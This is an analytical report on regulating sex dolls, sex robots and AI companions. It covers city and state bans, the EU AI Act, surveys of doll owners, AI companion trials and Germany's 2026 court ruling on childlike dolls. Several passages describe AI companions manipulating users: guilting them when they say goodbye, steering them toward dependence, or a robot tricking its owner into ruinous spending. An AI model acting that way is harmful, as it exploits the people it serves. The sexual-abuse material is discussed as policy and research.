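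People opposed the shop for different reasons. A group that campaigns against sex trafficking had collected more than 13,000 signatures. According to the minutes of the Houston City Council (2018) meeting the day before the vote, a member of the group argued that a robot brothel would let men "rehearse purchasing sex". A pastor said the business went against the word of God. Another speaker warned that virtual reality might be next and asked for rules that would not need changing every few months.

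The council's solution was narrower than some of these objections. Councilman Greg Travis said he didn't care what people did in their bedrooms, and called ordering a doll for home use "weird, but that's fine". Global News' *Houston short circuits Canadian company's plan to open robot brothel* reports that the company could still sell dolls for use off its premises.

Houston's ordinance was easier to defend than the Texas sales ban because it did not control what people did at home, which was the Fifth Circuit's objection to the ban. A total ban on adult businesses would be harder to defend. *Legal resistance to sex robots* cites a 1981 Supreme Court decision, *Schad v. Mount Ephraim*, under which cities may restrict where such businesses operate but may not exclude them altogether.

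Houston's approach would be hard to apply to AI companions because people mostly use them at home on their own phones. A city could forbid a company to rent out rooms with talking dolls, but it has no similar way to restrict the same persona in an app.

### Product safety and the EU AI Act

ISO 3533, the voluntary standard for sex toys, deals with physical safety, which none of these disputes was about. It sets requirements for the materials and design of products that touch the genitals or anus, and for the information that comes with them. It seems to cover the parts of a doll or robot made for intercourse. But a robot could meet the standard and still manipulate its owner or leak recordings of him.

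The legal scholar Francis Shen complained in The Conversation in 2019 that almost no one had considered how the US Consumer Product Safety Commission should regulate sex robots. He imagined a robot with toxic paint on its lips, or one strong enough to crush a finger while holding hands. He also worried about hacking and the intimate information a robot would store.

The European Union's AI Act covers some of what a safety test for materials would miss. Rigotti and Fosch-Villaronga (2025), in *Sex Robots and the AI Act*, note that the Act doesn't mention sex robots, but that their AI functions could place them in several of its risk categories. A doll without software is outside the Act altogether. For a robot, the Act's wording suggests the following:

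- If the robot talks to its owner, the provider must make sure he knows he is dealing with an AI system, unless that is obvious. It usually would be to someone who had bought a robot.
- If the robot infers emotions from its owner's face or voice, it would normally be high-risk. Once the relevant duties apply, its provider will have to manage risks, keep technical records and allow for human oversight.
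- If the robot uses manipulative or deceptive techniques that distort its owner's behaviour and cause significant harm, it is prohibited. The same goes for harmfully exploiting a vulnerability due to age or disability. A robot that tricked its owner into ruinous spending might be an example.

A robot could belong to more than one category, and a software update could move it from one to another. The emotion rule also treats robots and text-based companions differently, because the Act defines emotion recognition as working from biometric data, such as facial expressions or a voice. A robot that detected sadness in its owner's face would be subject to stricter rules than a chatbot that detected it in his messages, even if he revealed far more in writing.

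### Does American law ban first and relax later?

*Legal resistance to sex robots* predicts that sex robots will follow the same pattern as other unusual sexual practices in the United States. Legislators first ban the practice to protect public morality. Later, judges strike down the ban or police stop enforcing it. The article draws on Richard Posner, a federal judge who wrote in 1992 that most laws against disapproved sexual behaviour were "dead letters", although people vigorously resisted repealing them.

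The history of sex toys fits this fairly well. Courts struck down most of the challenged bans, Alabama's police seldom enforce theirs, and Sandy Springs never enforced its ban at all. Alabama's legislators have also repeatedly defeated bills to end the ban, which supports Posner's remark about repeal. But an unenforced law still marks people who break it as criminals, and it can deter businesses. The companies in the Texas case wanted to sell and advertise more but feared prosecution.

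Adult sex robots have not followed the pattern so far. The article expected some states to try to ban them outright, but no state is known to have done so. Perhaps robots are still too rare and expensive to attract much attention. They are also difficult to define. The maker of a robot that people regularly called a sex robot told Shen in an interview that it was meant for tasks such as preparing a child's lunch. A ban on devices "primarily" for sexual stimulation might not cover that robot.

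Bans on childlike dolls don't fit the pattern either. The article predicted that these bans would also weaken, because they face constitutional objections and are hard to enforce, but more states have passed them, including Kentucky in 2024. Bans seem to weaken only when people come to see a practice as harmless, and few people see childlike dolls that way.

The relaxation of these laws may not last. When the Supreme Court ended the constitutional right to abortion in 2022, Justice Clarence Thomas wrote that it should also reconsider *Lawrence*. No other justice joined his opinion, but if the Court overturned *Lawrence*, the Fifth Circuit's decision would lose its main support.

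Two recent Texas bills proposed restricting sales of "obscene devices", using a definition that is still in the state's penal code. Hickland's *H.B. No. 1549* would have allowed only sexually oriented businesses to sell them. 404 Media reported that this would force shops such as Walmart and Target to stop selling vibrators. Paxton's *S.B. No. 3003* would have required online sellers to check that buyers were adults, but the Free Speech Coalition's *Texas SB 3003* lists it among the bills that failed. Because both bills would have let adults go on buying sex toys, they are closer to the new companion laws than to the ban that the Fifth Circuit struck down.

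## What harm are dolls and AI companions said to cause, and what does research show?

Critics of sex dolls and robots mainly claim that childlike dolls lead some owners to abuse children, that dolls and robots encourage men to see women or children as objects, and that they draw people away from human relationships. Defenders claim that a doll can take the place of abuse.

Campaigners now extend the argument to AI companions. Esther's *The threat ‘porn tech’ poses to our shared humanity* (2026) is a speech by the policy adviser of Nordic Model Now!, a group that opposes prostitution. It was given at a February 2026 event that covered sex robots and "AI girlfriends".

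For years, hardly anyone had data on any of these claims. Harper and Lievesley (2020) reviewed the literature in *Sex Doll Ownership* and concluded that most arguments reflected the philosophical positions of the scholars making them. Since then, researchers have surveyed doll owners and run trials that randomly assign people to use a chatbot. The trials are better evidence, but they mostly concern loneliness and dependence, while the criminal bans on dolls are based on fears of sexual abuse.

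### Escalation from dolls to abuse

Supporters of the escalation claim say that repeated sex with a childlike doll gradually strengthens the owner's attraction to children, because orgasm rewards it. They argue that he also becomes less aware of the harm that abuse does, because the doll never resists or shows pain. Eventually, on this account, the doll no longer satisfies him and he turns to a child. Each step is plausible, but an owner's attraction could grow stronger without him ever abusing a child.

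Collective Shout, an Australian group that campaigns against the sexual exploitation of women and girls, says that access to dolls and AI-generated abuse images encourages abuse, and denies that they are "victimless". As evidence it cites a book by its campaigns manager, Caitlin Roper, who has collected cases of men who owned childlike dolls and also offended against children. Some had commissioned dolls that looked like children they knew.

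These cases are disturbing, but they can't show how often owners offend or whether the doll contributed. Police tend to find dolls when they search the homes of people they already suspect, so they seldom learn of owners who have done nothing else illegal. British prosecutors made a more cautious claim in a press release quoted in *Regulating Child Sex Robots* (Danaher, 2019), calling doll cases alarming because the dolls "can be an indicator of other offending". That could be true, and useful to police, even if dolls never caused an offence.

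Collective Shout also relies on *Exploring the implications of child sex dolls*, a 2019 review by Rick Brown and Jane Shelling for the Australian Institute of Criminology. They searched six databases and found almost no empirical studies of doll use, so they drew on research about people who view child abuse images. Even that research did not clearly support the idea that offenders escalate from viewing images to contact offences. Official records typically showed that fewer than 7% of image offenders went on to commit a contact offence, although offenders' own accounts suggested that the true figure could be much higher.

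Brown and Shelling called escalation "currently unproven", a qualification that Collective Shout leaves out. But they also thought it "reasonable to assume" that dolls could make abuse more likely by desensitising their owners, while noting that there was no evidence of any therapeutic benefit. In *Exploring the Ownership of Child-Like Sex Dolls*, Harper and Lievesley (2022) raise what seems a fair objection. Neither hypothesis had any direct evidence behind it, yet Brown and Shelling treated the harm as a reasonable assumption and counted the lack of evidence only against the benefit.

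The review also raised the danger that an abuser might use a doll to persuade a child that sex with an adult is normal. It cited an Australian case in which a man did this with an inflatable adult doll, but found no evidence of anyone using a childlike doll in this way.

### The first survey of people who own childlike dolls

Harper and Lievesley, psychologists at Nottingham Trent University, published what they believe was the first empirical study of owners of childlike dolls. They advertised an anonymous online survey on forums for doll owners and on two support forums for people attracted to children. Their final sample was 205 men, of whom 85 owned a childlike doll and 120 were attracted to children but owned no doll.

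The men read five imaginary scenarios of child abuse and rated how aroused they would be, how likely they would be to do the same, and how much they would enjoy it. Only 79 men completed this part. On a scale from 1 to 7, the owners averaged 2.14 and the non-owners 3.00. The gap was about 0.61 standard deviations, which psychologists usually call a medium-sized effect.

The survey also asked about sexual offences since the age of 18.

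| Self-reported conduct since age 18 | Doll owners answering yes | Non-owners answering yes |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual contact with someone under 16 | 15 of 74 (20%) | 16 of 102 (16%) |
| Sex with someone who did not consent | 10 of 74 (14%) | 8 of 101 (8%) |
| Obtaining or viewing indecent images of children | 36 of 74 (49%) | 63 of 101 (62%) |

None of these differences was statistically significant, but a sample of this size could easily miss a real difference in either direction. The questions also covered a man's whole adult life, so an owner who answered yes may have offended before or after he bought the doll. The escalation claim is only about offences committed afterwards.

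Harper and Lievesley ran a further analysis that took account of twenty characteristics at once, including age, personality and attachment style. Owners now appeared to expect more enjoyment from abuse than non-owners did, which reversed the result of a simpler analysis. At most 79 men answered the abuse questions, too few for a stable result with twenty characteristics, so the reversal is probably weak evidence about doll owners. The researchers thought that their data supported neither the view that dolls protect children nor the view that dolls endanger them. They preferred a third view, that dolls meet needs for sex, attachment and predictability and may have no bearing on offending.

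### Why surveys of owners cannot settle cause and effect

If the owners really were less interested in abuse than the non-owners, the doll might have reduced their interest, or men with less interest in real children might have been more likely to choose a doll in the first place. We can't distinguish between these explanations with a survey that was given to each person only once.

The choice of participants causes another problem. Harper and Lievesley could reach only men who used certain forums and volunteered. A man whose doll use had led to an offence might be in prison, or might have good reason to avoid a questionnaire about it. A man who threw his doll away because it made his urges worse would not count as an owner. The comparison group was also unusual, since it came from forums where people seek support with their attraction to children.

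Owners also had a reason to make themselves look harmless, because legislators were debating bans at the time. The survey's anonymity should have encouraged honesty by protecting them from the police, but they still had an interest in influencing the debate. Harper and Lievesley also acknowledge that nobody has shown that scores on the abuse questions predict what people do.

In summarising the study for a wider audience, Nottingham Trent University stated that the researchers found no evidence that ownership "increases the risk of sexual offending". This is accurate, but a reader could easily take it as evidence of safety. The study had no way to detect an increase in risk, so it cannot rule one out. Germany's constitutional judges later had to decide what legislators may do when the evidence is this weak.

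Harper and Lievesley suggest a better study, which would recruit people when they buy a doll and question them repeatedly afterwards. This would at least show which differences existed before they owned the doll. In a country that bans the dolls, however, researchers would have to recruit people while they were committing a crime.

### Substitution, and what owners say about it

The substitution claim is that a doll might give people who are attracted to children an outlet for desires they must never act on with a child, and so reduce the pressure to offend. It rests on the view, common among clinicians, that people do not choose this attraction and that therapy cannot remove it. The roboticist Ronald Arkin made the best-known version of the argument in 2014, when he suggested that childlike robots might be used to treat paedophiles the way methadone is used to treat heroin addicts. *In defence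 of sex machines* (2015), by the computer scientist Kate Devlin, argued more broadly that sex robots could be a valid way to develop existing work on treating sex offenders with virtual reality.

Kathleen Richardson's Campaign Against Sex Robots entirely rejects the claim that childlike dolls could prevent abuse. Its *For the Humanity of Women and Girls* lists opposition to "therapeutic" childlike dolls among its goals. Other critics say the claim misunderstands abuse, which they see as more about domination than sexual satisfaction. That is a good objection to expecting dolls to prevent most abuse, since many abusers are not paedophiles, but it doesn't rule out a benefit for some paedophiles.

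The evidence in favour of dolls comes mostly from their owners. In *Child-like sex dolls*, Desbuleux and Fuss (2024) review the research, including their own online survey of 224 doll users, some attracted to adults and some to children. Both groups remembered masturbating less and watching less pornography after they began using dolls. Those attracted to children reported the larger fall in compulsive sexual behaviour, and a few said their sexual interest in real children had declined. But people's memories of how they behaved before buying something are unreliable, especially when they want to justify the purchase.

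Desbuleux and Fuss also asked owners of childlike dolls, most of them subject to the German ban, how bans had affected them. Many described stigma and psychological distress, and some could not tell whether the law covered their doll. Only a few said they had given up their doll. A minority thought they had become more likely to offend because they had lost an alternative. Legislators should take this seriously, but owners who want the ban repealed have a reason to say it.

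One result from Harper and Lievesley's survey counts slightly against substitution. After separate questions about sexual and emotional purposes, owners could describe in their own words any other purposes their dolls served. Only one of the 85 mentioned preventing an offence, while 17 mentioned photography or art. Some men may have felt that their earlier answers already covered prevention.

Supporters of the claim sometimes point instead to national statistics, such as the fall in reported child sexual abuse in the Czech Republic after pornography became legal and widely available. Danaher replies that crime in general fell in many countries over similar periods, for many reasons, and that most child abuse goes unreported. He also doubts that releasing a desire weakens it. In one experiment, people who hit a punching bag while imagining someone who had angered them became more likely to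 punish that person afterwards. Findings about anger may not apply to sexual desire, though, and no comparable experiment has used dolls.

Escalation and substitution could both occur, in different people, as Denmark's Sexological Clinic suggested when parliament consulted it. If dolls restrained some owners and encouraged others, a survey might show no average effect even though some children were safer and others were in more danger. The numbers affected might not be small, because 79% of the non-owners in Harper and Lievesley's survey said they would consider owning a doll.

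### Childlike personas

No one has properly tested either claim on AI companions with childlike personas, which may be among the "digital equivalents" of dolls that worry the Centre to End All Sexual Exploitation (CEASE). Research on chatbots has no obvious counterpart even to the surveys of doll owners.

One part of the escalation claim applies more strongly to an AI companion than to a plain doll. Harper and Lievesley note that a robot resembling a child might appear to consent, which could reinforce an owner's belief that children can agree to sex. The owner of a silent doll has to imagine this consent, but a chatbot can express it in words, repeatedly. Supporters of the escalation claim have also often argued that dolls are worse than images because sex with a doll is physically closer to abuse, but a companion has no body.

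An AI companion's operator could see from its records whether a user's requests became more extreme over several months. Researchers cannot track the use of a doll kept in a bedroom this way. But the operator could not tell from those records whether the user harmed anyone offline, which is what the bans are meant to prevent.

### Seeing women as objects

The objectification claim is the main argument against dolls and robots that resemble adult women. Richardson launched her campaign in September 2015, when she was at De Montfort University in Leicester. Danaher, Earp and Sandberg, in *Should we campaign against sex robots?*, reconstruct her reasoning as an analogy:

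1. Prostitution is wrong, particularly because the buyer treats the seller as an object.
2. Developers are modelling relations with sex robots on relations between buyers and prostitutes.
3. Relations with sex robots will therefore be wrong in similar ways.
4. People should therefore campaign against sex robots.

The second premise is aimed at David Levy, whose 2007 book on love and sex with robots compared buying a robot with paying a prostitute. Danaher, Earp and Sandberg dispute the first premise, citing research in which many clients wanted mutual respect and intimacy. They add that customers also ignore the feelings of massage therapists and carpenters, and nobody concludes that those trades should end. Their strongest objection is to the argument's last step, because a relationship can be morally bad without justifying a ban on the technology involved. They could not tell whether Richardson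 wanted a ban or only more thought from engineers.

The campaign's current list of goals is clearer. It begins with "To abolish pornbots in the form of women and girls".

Carlotta Rigotti, who co-wrote a study of robots and the EU AI Act, shares many of Richardson's concerns but not her conclusion. She told Bongers (2025), in *Why smart sex robots are far from harmless*, that most sex robots look like women in pornographic films and that buyers can use them to act out a rape. She added that a man who dominates a robot he owns may start to think of women as property too. But Rigotti opposes a general ban because she thinks nobody would enforce it and it would not end the oppression of women. She would make simulated rape impossible and encourage companies to design robots for women and for gay, bisexual and transgender customers.

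Danaher, a legal philosopher, has also argued that the message a robot conveys depends on its design. For example, designers could program a robot to refuse sex sometimes and to signal agreement clearly at other times. This would answer the complaint that robots always consent, but it might create another problem, because the owner could override a refusal.

Research on owners of adult dolls gives the critics some support. PsyPost's *Owners of sex dolls are less prone to sexual aggression* reports on a survey of 158 owners by Harper, Lievesley and Katie Wanless. The owners felt more entitled to sex than non-owners and were more likely to see women as sex objects. But the researchers found that owners were no more inclined towards sexual aggression, and suggested that dolls might protect against it. As in the study of childlike dolls, the men reported on themselves, and the researchers could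 not tell whether the attitudes or the doll came first.

An interview study suggests that doll owners' negative attitudes towards women may sometimes come before they buy a doll. According to a summary on the website of Culture Reframed, a group that campaigns against pornography, many of the owners had a history of bad or broken relationships, which had led them to see women as hostile and hard to understand. Such a view may lead a man to buy a doll, and the doll could then make the view harder to change because it will never contradict him.

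In another study, Desbuleux and Fuss compared owners who treated their doll as a partner with owners who used it only as a sex toy, with about half in each group. The men who treated their doll as a partner were moderately more hostile to women, and more of them said that owning a doll had changed their attitudes towards women. The study compared owners only with other owners, so it cannot support Culture Reframed's conclusion that doll owners in general are hostile to women. PsyPost's *Researchers astonished by the number of individuals who consider dolls to be their ideal romantic partner* describes the statistical link between humanising a doll and hostility as weak.

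The study found more hostility among men who humanised their dolls than among men who regarded them as mere things, though one might have expected the reverse. The finding could matter for AI companions because almost everything about them encourages users to treat them as people. If humanising a product increases hostility, a chatbot with a name, a memory and an affectionate manner might have a larger effect than a doll. But the study measured participants only once, and men who already disliked women may have been more likely to want an artificial partner. *Invisible No More* (McGlynn, McDermott and colleagues, 2026) examines AI chatbots as a new source of violence against women and girls, a broader subject than the attitudes of people who have AI companions.

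### Withdrawal from other people

Richardson's campaign originally said that sex robots would "further reduce human empathy", as Gizmodo reported, on the theory that people develop empathy only through mutual relationships. A robot or AI companion requires nothing in return. Someone who gets used to that may lose patience with the moods and needs of human partners, and may gradually stop looking for one.

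Defenders usually reply that few people will choose a machine over a human partner. In *Sex Robots Are Here… and It's OK*, written for the libertarian magazine Reason, Brown (2025) counts erotic chatbots as sex robots, though not the embodied kind people worried about a decade ago. She expects most users to treat them as an occasional fantasy, much like a telephone sex line, because people want to feel that their desire is mutual. A small minority may prefer a chatbot to a human partner, but she thinks many of them would not have had a relationship anyway and that other people should "let them be". The philosopher Neil McArthur similarly argues that robots could bring sexual satisfaction to people who would otherwise go without it.

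Brown's argument is reasonable for most adults, but it doesn't cover people who could have had a relationship and stopped trying because a companion was easier. The doll surveys don't show how many such people there are. The owners of childlike dolls in Harper and Lievesley's study had sex with a doll about eight times a month on average and with a person about twice. About three-quarters were single. In the study of adult dolls, owners with a doll partner were more likely than other owners to be single or divorced. These findings could mean either that dolls had replaced human partners or that men without partners had bought dolls.

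### Trials of AI companions

Researchers can test withdrawal and dependence much more directly with chatbots than with dolls. They can legally assign volunteers at random to use a chatbot or do a different activity, vary the chatbot's voice or manner, and record how long each person talks to it. Random assignment should make the groups similar at the start, so any later difference probably comes from the product.

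The most encouraging results concern short-term loneliness. Julian De Freitas and colleagues, in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2025), compared talking to a companion with talking to another person, watching YouTube and doing nothing. Talking to the companion reduced loneliness about as much as talking to a person did, and more than watching YouTube. In a separate week-long study, people felt less lonely after each day's conversation. Participants also underestimated how much the companion would help.

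In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), Rose Guingrich and Michael Graziano looked for effects that last beyond a single conversation. They assigned 183 people either to chat with a companion or to play word games for ten minutes a day over 21 days. The companion had no significant effect on social health or relationships overall. However, people with a stronger desire for social connection tended to see the chatbot as more human, and those who did reported larger effects on their relationships with family and friends.

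In a larger trial, reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), Cathy Mengying Fang and colleagues followed 981 people for four weeks as they used ChatGPT. The researchers randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversation. Voice initially seemed better than text at limiting loneliness and emotional dependence, but the advantage shrank among heavy users. People assigned to personal conversations became slightly lonelier than those who could talk about anything, though they tended to be less dependent.

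The result that attracted most attention was that people who used the chatbot more each day were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable with other people. Participants chose how long to talk, and lonely people may simply have talked for longer. This part of the trial therefore has the same weakness as the doll surveys, though critics often cite it as proof that companions make people withdraw. The trial also cannot show whether people would have been better off without a chatbot, because everyone in it had one.

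The best evidence on dependence comes from *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), by Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues, whose trials involved 3,532 people. The researchers adjusted an AI model's internal activity to make its behavior toward users more or less relationship-seeking. They borrowed a distinction from addiction research between liking something, the pleasure it gives, and wanting it, the urge to have it again.

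Over four weeks, people enjoyed the relationship-seeking versions less and less, but they became more attached and more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. Moderately relationship-seeking versions were the most appealing and produced the strongest attachment. A month of use brought no discernible improvement in psychological or social health.

This pattern is worrying because a company that measures success by how often people return would see it as good news. But a rise in wanting is not addiction, and the participants had joined a study rather than spent years with a persona they had chosen. The trials lasted a month at most, and none was about erotic companions. Their results for adults also may not hold for teenagers, whom most of the new state laws try to protect.

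Surveys of established users fill some of this gap, although they can't show cause. Yutong Zhang and colleagues, in *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025), studied 1,131 users of Character.AI. People with smaller social networks were more likely to use its chatbots for companionship, and those who did so reported lower wellbeing, especially if they used them intensively. Companions may make people unhappy, or unhappy people with few friends may look for companions, and the results fit both explanations equally well.

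*Me Myself and AI* (2025), a report on young people by the British think tank Autonomy Institute, says that early research suggests AI companions relieve loneliness, while other studies point to a risk of emotional dependency and addiction. The trials suggest that these findings are compatible. A conversation can make someone feel less lonely that night without improving their social life over a month, and they may want the next conversation more even as they enjoy it less.

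Dependence is also a more serious concern with companions than with dolls. Many owners love their dolls, but a doll cannot encourage the attachment. A companion can prompt its user to come back, and some respond to a goodbye by making the user feel guilty. Several legislatures require reminders that the companion is a machine, but users can become attached even when they know this.

### Danaher's proposal to experiment before banning

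In 2017 Danaher proposed treating sex robots as a social experiment instead of deciding in advance whether to ban them. He started from the familiar problem that a new technology is easy to control at first, when nobody knows what it will do, but hard to control once its effects are clear, because so many people use it by then. Banning it early may sacrifice real benefits, while leaving it alone may allow harm that is hard to reverse.

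His solution was to introduce robots gradually, collect data from the start and keep the ability to stop. He adapted sixteen conditions from the philosopher Ibo van de Poel, who had modelled them on the ethics of medical research. Companies would have to:

- look for other ways to learn about the risks before releasing a robot;
- monitor its effects while protecting users' privacy;
- begin on a small scale and contain any harm;
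- inform the people taking part and let them withdraw;
- give extra protection to vulnerable people;
- reverse any harm or compensate for it.

The conditions also require approval by a democratically legitimate body. Danaher was unsure about deciding this by majority vote, because a majority could impose an experiment on the minority most likely to suffer from it.

The condition about withdrawal is the hardest to meet. A buyer can stop using a robot, but if robots make men more contemptuous of women, the harm will fall on women who never agreed to the experiment. Danaher admits he does not know how they could withdraw. Monitoring is also a problem because it requires collecting data about people's sex lives. Someone who thinks sex robots degrade women regardless of their effects has no reason to wait for the experiment's results.

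The results may also never be clear. Danaher points out that researchers have studied pornography for more than forty years and still disagree about whether it makes men more aggressive. He hoped that planning the research before robots became common would prevent similar disagreement, but most of the difficulties in studying pornography would also apply to studying robots.

### His exception for childlike robots, and the reply

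Two years later Danaher argued against extending the experiment to childlike robots. He accepts that if Arkin's methadone idea proved correct, it would justify letting licensed therapists use them. But a test costs time and money that could go to other ways of protecting children, so it should have a reasonable chance of success, and he gives four reasons for doubting that it would:

1. Existing therapy teaches people to control their desires and sometimes suppresses them with drugs. It doesn't look for another outlet.
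2. Experiments on anger suggest that expressing a feeling tends to strengthen it.
3. Psychology and medicine produce too many unreliable findings, because of small samples, selective publication and pressure to report positive results.
4. Most paedophiles and most abuse remain hidden, so researchers would struggle to recruit a proper sample or measure offences accurately.

Desbuleux and Fuss, who want supervised trials, give grounds for questioning the first reason. Danaher's example of good practice was Germany's Dunkelfeld project, which treats people attracted to children. In a later six-year follow-up, 86% of participants said they had committed new or additional sexual offences after therapy. Nearly all of these offences involved abuse images rather than contact with a child. The study had no control group, so it does not show that the therapy failed, but it suggests that existing treatment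 does not work well enough to make alternatives pointless.

They would include dolls in an established treatment programme, where therapists could watch for good and bad effects. Clinicians would need a special licence to possess the dolls, the kind of exception the Danish government refused to make.

Danaher's fourth reason is the hardest to answer. If dolls reduced the share of participants who committed a contact offence during a trial from 7% to 5%, researchers would need roughly 2,200 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, even if they learned of every offence. Harper and Lievesley's study had 205 participants in total. A smaller trial could still measure compulsive behaviour or sexual preoccupation, but legislators would then have to assume that changes in these led to changes in abuse.

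Danaher calls a cautious trial "reasonable and defensible", though he would not run one. He would want researchers to register each study in advance, publish negative results and refuse money from companies with an interest in the outcome. They would also need a plan for cancelling the experiment and keeping the robots out of general circulation.

Danaher's original proposal suits ordinary AI companions better than it suited robots. Loneliness and dependence are common enough to measure in samples of a few hundred or a few thousand, and researchers can recruit adult users openly. An operator can give a new feature to a small random group and remove it if people become too dependent. Childlike personas would still present the difficulties he describes, because researchers would again have to measure hidden offences against children.

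His conditions about funding and publication would matter at least as much for companions. Operators can already compare versions of a chatbot to see which keeps people talking, and they hold the data that outside researchers would need. A regulator could require them to measure loneliness and dependence in the same tests and publish the results. Participants would also need help when a trial ends. Replika users who lost erotic role-play in 2023 had no say in the change, and abruptly removing or altering a companion at the end of a trial could hurt the people who had become most attached to it.

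## Can a state ban a private sexual object when the evidence of harm is uncertain?

On 21 May 2026, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court upheld section 184l, the country's ban on childlike sex dolls, by six votes to two. The court accepted that scientists don't yet know whether the dolls make abuse more or less likely, and held that parliament could ban them anyway. It published the decision, *Sexpuppen mit kindlichem Erscheinungsbild* (Bundesverfassungsgericht, 2026), in July, together with a dissent by Justice Thomas Offenloch.

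### The challenge to the ban

Two men who describe themselves as paedophiles brought the case in June 2022. One said his doll had given him a feeling of closeness and had probably helped him be sure he would never offend. The other had owned childlike dolls since 2015 and destroyed them because of the ban. He had also begun building one himself. Both said that losing their dolls had harmed their mental health.

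The people challenging the ban did not have to wait for a prosecution, because the court does not expect anyone to break a law before challenging it. The judges also let them challenge the offences for makers and sellers, since parliament had banned the trade partly to stop people like them from getting a doll. Cases under section 184l are rare. Police recorded 52 in 2025.

Parliament had little evidence when it passed the ban. In August 2020, its research service found no studies of the dolls' effects, although it reported that most commentators thought escalation more plausible than substitution. That November, the justice minister said that protecting children came first because nobody knew what effects the dolls had. Six experts discussed the proposed offence at a committee hearing in December. Four opposed it, mainly for lack of evidence, and a fifth was sceptical. Only Julia Bussweiler,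 a prosecutor, supported it. Parliament passed the section unchanged in March 2021.

### The untouchable core of private life

The German constitution protects a general right of personality, which includes a right to sexual self-determination. The judges held that this right covers masturbation, because sexuality does not require a partner. Section 184l doesn't punish using a doll, but hardly anyone can use one without acquiring or possessing it. The judges therefore treated the ban as a serious interference with the right.

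The state can usually justify interfering with private life if it has a good enough reason, but no reason can justify interfering with what the judges call the core of private life. Sexual expression often belongs to this core, but not when it encroaches on another person. The two men argued that someone who masturbates at home with a doll affects nobody else.

The majority disagreed. In its view, parliament was entitled to assume that using the dolls could put children at risk, and because of this possible effect on others, even secret use fell outside the core. The judges could therefore weigh the owner's freedom against the protection of children.

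Offenloch considered private masturbation a textbook example of conduct within the core. He argued that absolute protection only matters for conduct that touches other people's interests, so some connection with others can't be enough to remove it. Removing it depends on how direct and strong the connection is. A doll owner has to make a further free decision before he abuses a child, and until then his use of the doll has not affected anyone. Offenloch compared using the doll to having evil thoughts, which also tend to precede assaults and make them more likely.

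The law often forbids conduct that becomes harmful only through a later decision, such as owning a gun without a licence. Those laws don't support the majority's reasoning, because nobody thinks gun ownership belongs to the core of private life. Under the majority's reasoning, even a grave, proven danger can't justify intruding on that core, yet an unproven one is enough to place conduct outside it. This is awkward, because the core then protects only conduct that parliament could not plausibly suspect of leading to harm.

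### How much evidence parliament needed

Outside the core, the ban had to pass the proportionality test, which meant it needed a legitimate aim and had to be suitable, necessary and not excessive. Everyone accepted that protecting children from sexual violence is a legitimate aim. The judges disagreed about whether parliament had enough reason to believe that dolls endanger children.

The court can review such a belief loosely, asking only whether parliament was obviously wrong, or strictly, examining the substance closely. The majority chose a standard in between, under which parliament's assessment must be tenable. The severity of the interference called for some strictness, but the state also has a constitutional duty to protect children, and parliament had no way of obtaining reliable knowledge.

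Judges normally may not resolve factual doubts against the person whose rights are at stake without further justification. But when science can't settle a question, the majority said, parliament need only make a reasonable assessment of the information it can get. The justification is that someone has to decide, and voters elected the legislators to do so.

The majority found support for parliament's assessment in three places:

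- Klaus Beier, a sexologist at the Charité hospital in Berlin and spokesman for a network that works to prevent abuse, had said on television that dolls might loosen paedophiles' control over their behaviour. A colleague in Ulm had expressed similar concerns.
- Bussweiler had told the committee that police were increasingly finding the dolls when they investigated sexual offences against children.
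- Britain's National Crime Agency had reported that, when the discovery of a doll led to a search, officers also found digital child abuse images in the suspect's home in 75% of cases.

The judges also cited a contrary study, published in 2026, in which Lievesley and Harper concluded that dolls and other fictional sexual material might make paedophiles less likely to offend. The majority thought that different owners might react differently, so parliament could act on the risk without assuming that most owners were dangerous. Parliament also did not have to wait for better studies, because researchers say such studies are very hard to carry out.

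Offenloch accepted the tenability standard but thought the ban failed it. He didn't consider a belief tenable merely because nobody can refute it. He thought a parliament that limits rights this severely needs at least some findings that support its view, and that the majority had none. He objected that paedophiles are probably overrepresented among both doll owners and abusers, so the two groups would overlap even if dolls had no effect, and he made the same objection to the British figure. He understood Beier to say in one of the broadcasts that he had not seen an increased danger among his few patients. The colleague in Ulm had reported that seven patients did not expect a doll to stop them offending, which concerns the dolls' benefits rather than their dangers.

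Offenloch is right about the overlap. The British figure is even weaker evidence because it concerns images, not assaults. The only other evidence is the clinicians' worries, which deserve some weight, but a few remarks on television are a weak basis for an offence that can lead to prison.

Offenloch also criticised how parliament reached its decision. In a case about pandemic restrictions, the court had taken into account that legislators had studied the relevant science. He found no serious attempt to do so here, only debates overlaid with morality. Parliament did hold a hearing, but the six experts who discussed the ban all worked in law or criminology, and legislators ignored the doubts of five of them. In the majority's view, the constitution governs the law parliament passes and does not usually prescribe how parliament must justify it.

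The majority's approach also gives parliament more freedom when knowledge is hard to obtain, so parliament has little reason to pay for research that might reduce that freedom. A court could correct this by requiring parliament to review the ban once better studies appear, but the majority set no such condition.

### The fear that abuse will come to seem normal

According to the majority, Parliament also wanted to keep the dolls from gradually making sexual acts with children seem normal, which could lower inhibitions among people who had never owned a doll. The judges relied on an earlier decision about depictions of violence, in which the court said that even pure fiction can offend against human dignity if it presents people as objects for others to use as they like. Such a depiction may reduce viewers' respect for real people. The majority thought a childlike doll made for sex presents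 children as objects in the same way.

Offenloch found this danger far-fetched. He argued that sex with children is an absolute taboo, already reinforced by heavy sentences for abuse, and doubted that dolls, which everyone can see are artificial, put it at risk. He also noted that the bill referred only to sending society a "signal", so the theory about normalisation came from the judges. Judges may consider aims that parliament never stated, but the reason for deferring to parliament is that elected legislators have assessed the danger, and here they had not done so.

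The majority considered the two aims legitimate and sufficient "at least in combination" to justify the ban. Offenloch replied that aims that can't justify a ban separately can't do so together. He cited Winfried Hassemer's dissent from the court's February 2008 decision upholding the ban on incest between siblings. Thurn's *Eugenik und Moralschutz durch Strafrecht*, a commentary on that ruling, describes Hassemer as the court's vice-president and its rapporteur for criminal law.

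Offenloch's point holds if there is no evidence for either danger, because combining two unfounded fears adds no evidence. It is less convincing if both dangers are real but small. If each of two independent harms has a 10% chance of occurring, there is a 19% chance that at least one will. A legislature might reasonably act on a 19% risk but not on a 10% one.

### Why a ban on advertising and sales to minors was not enough

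A measure is suitable under German law if it can help achieve its aim, even if it doesn't succeed in every case. Once the judges had accepted the two dangers, the ban easily met this requirement because it keeps dolls away from people who would use them.

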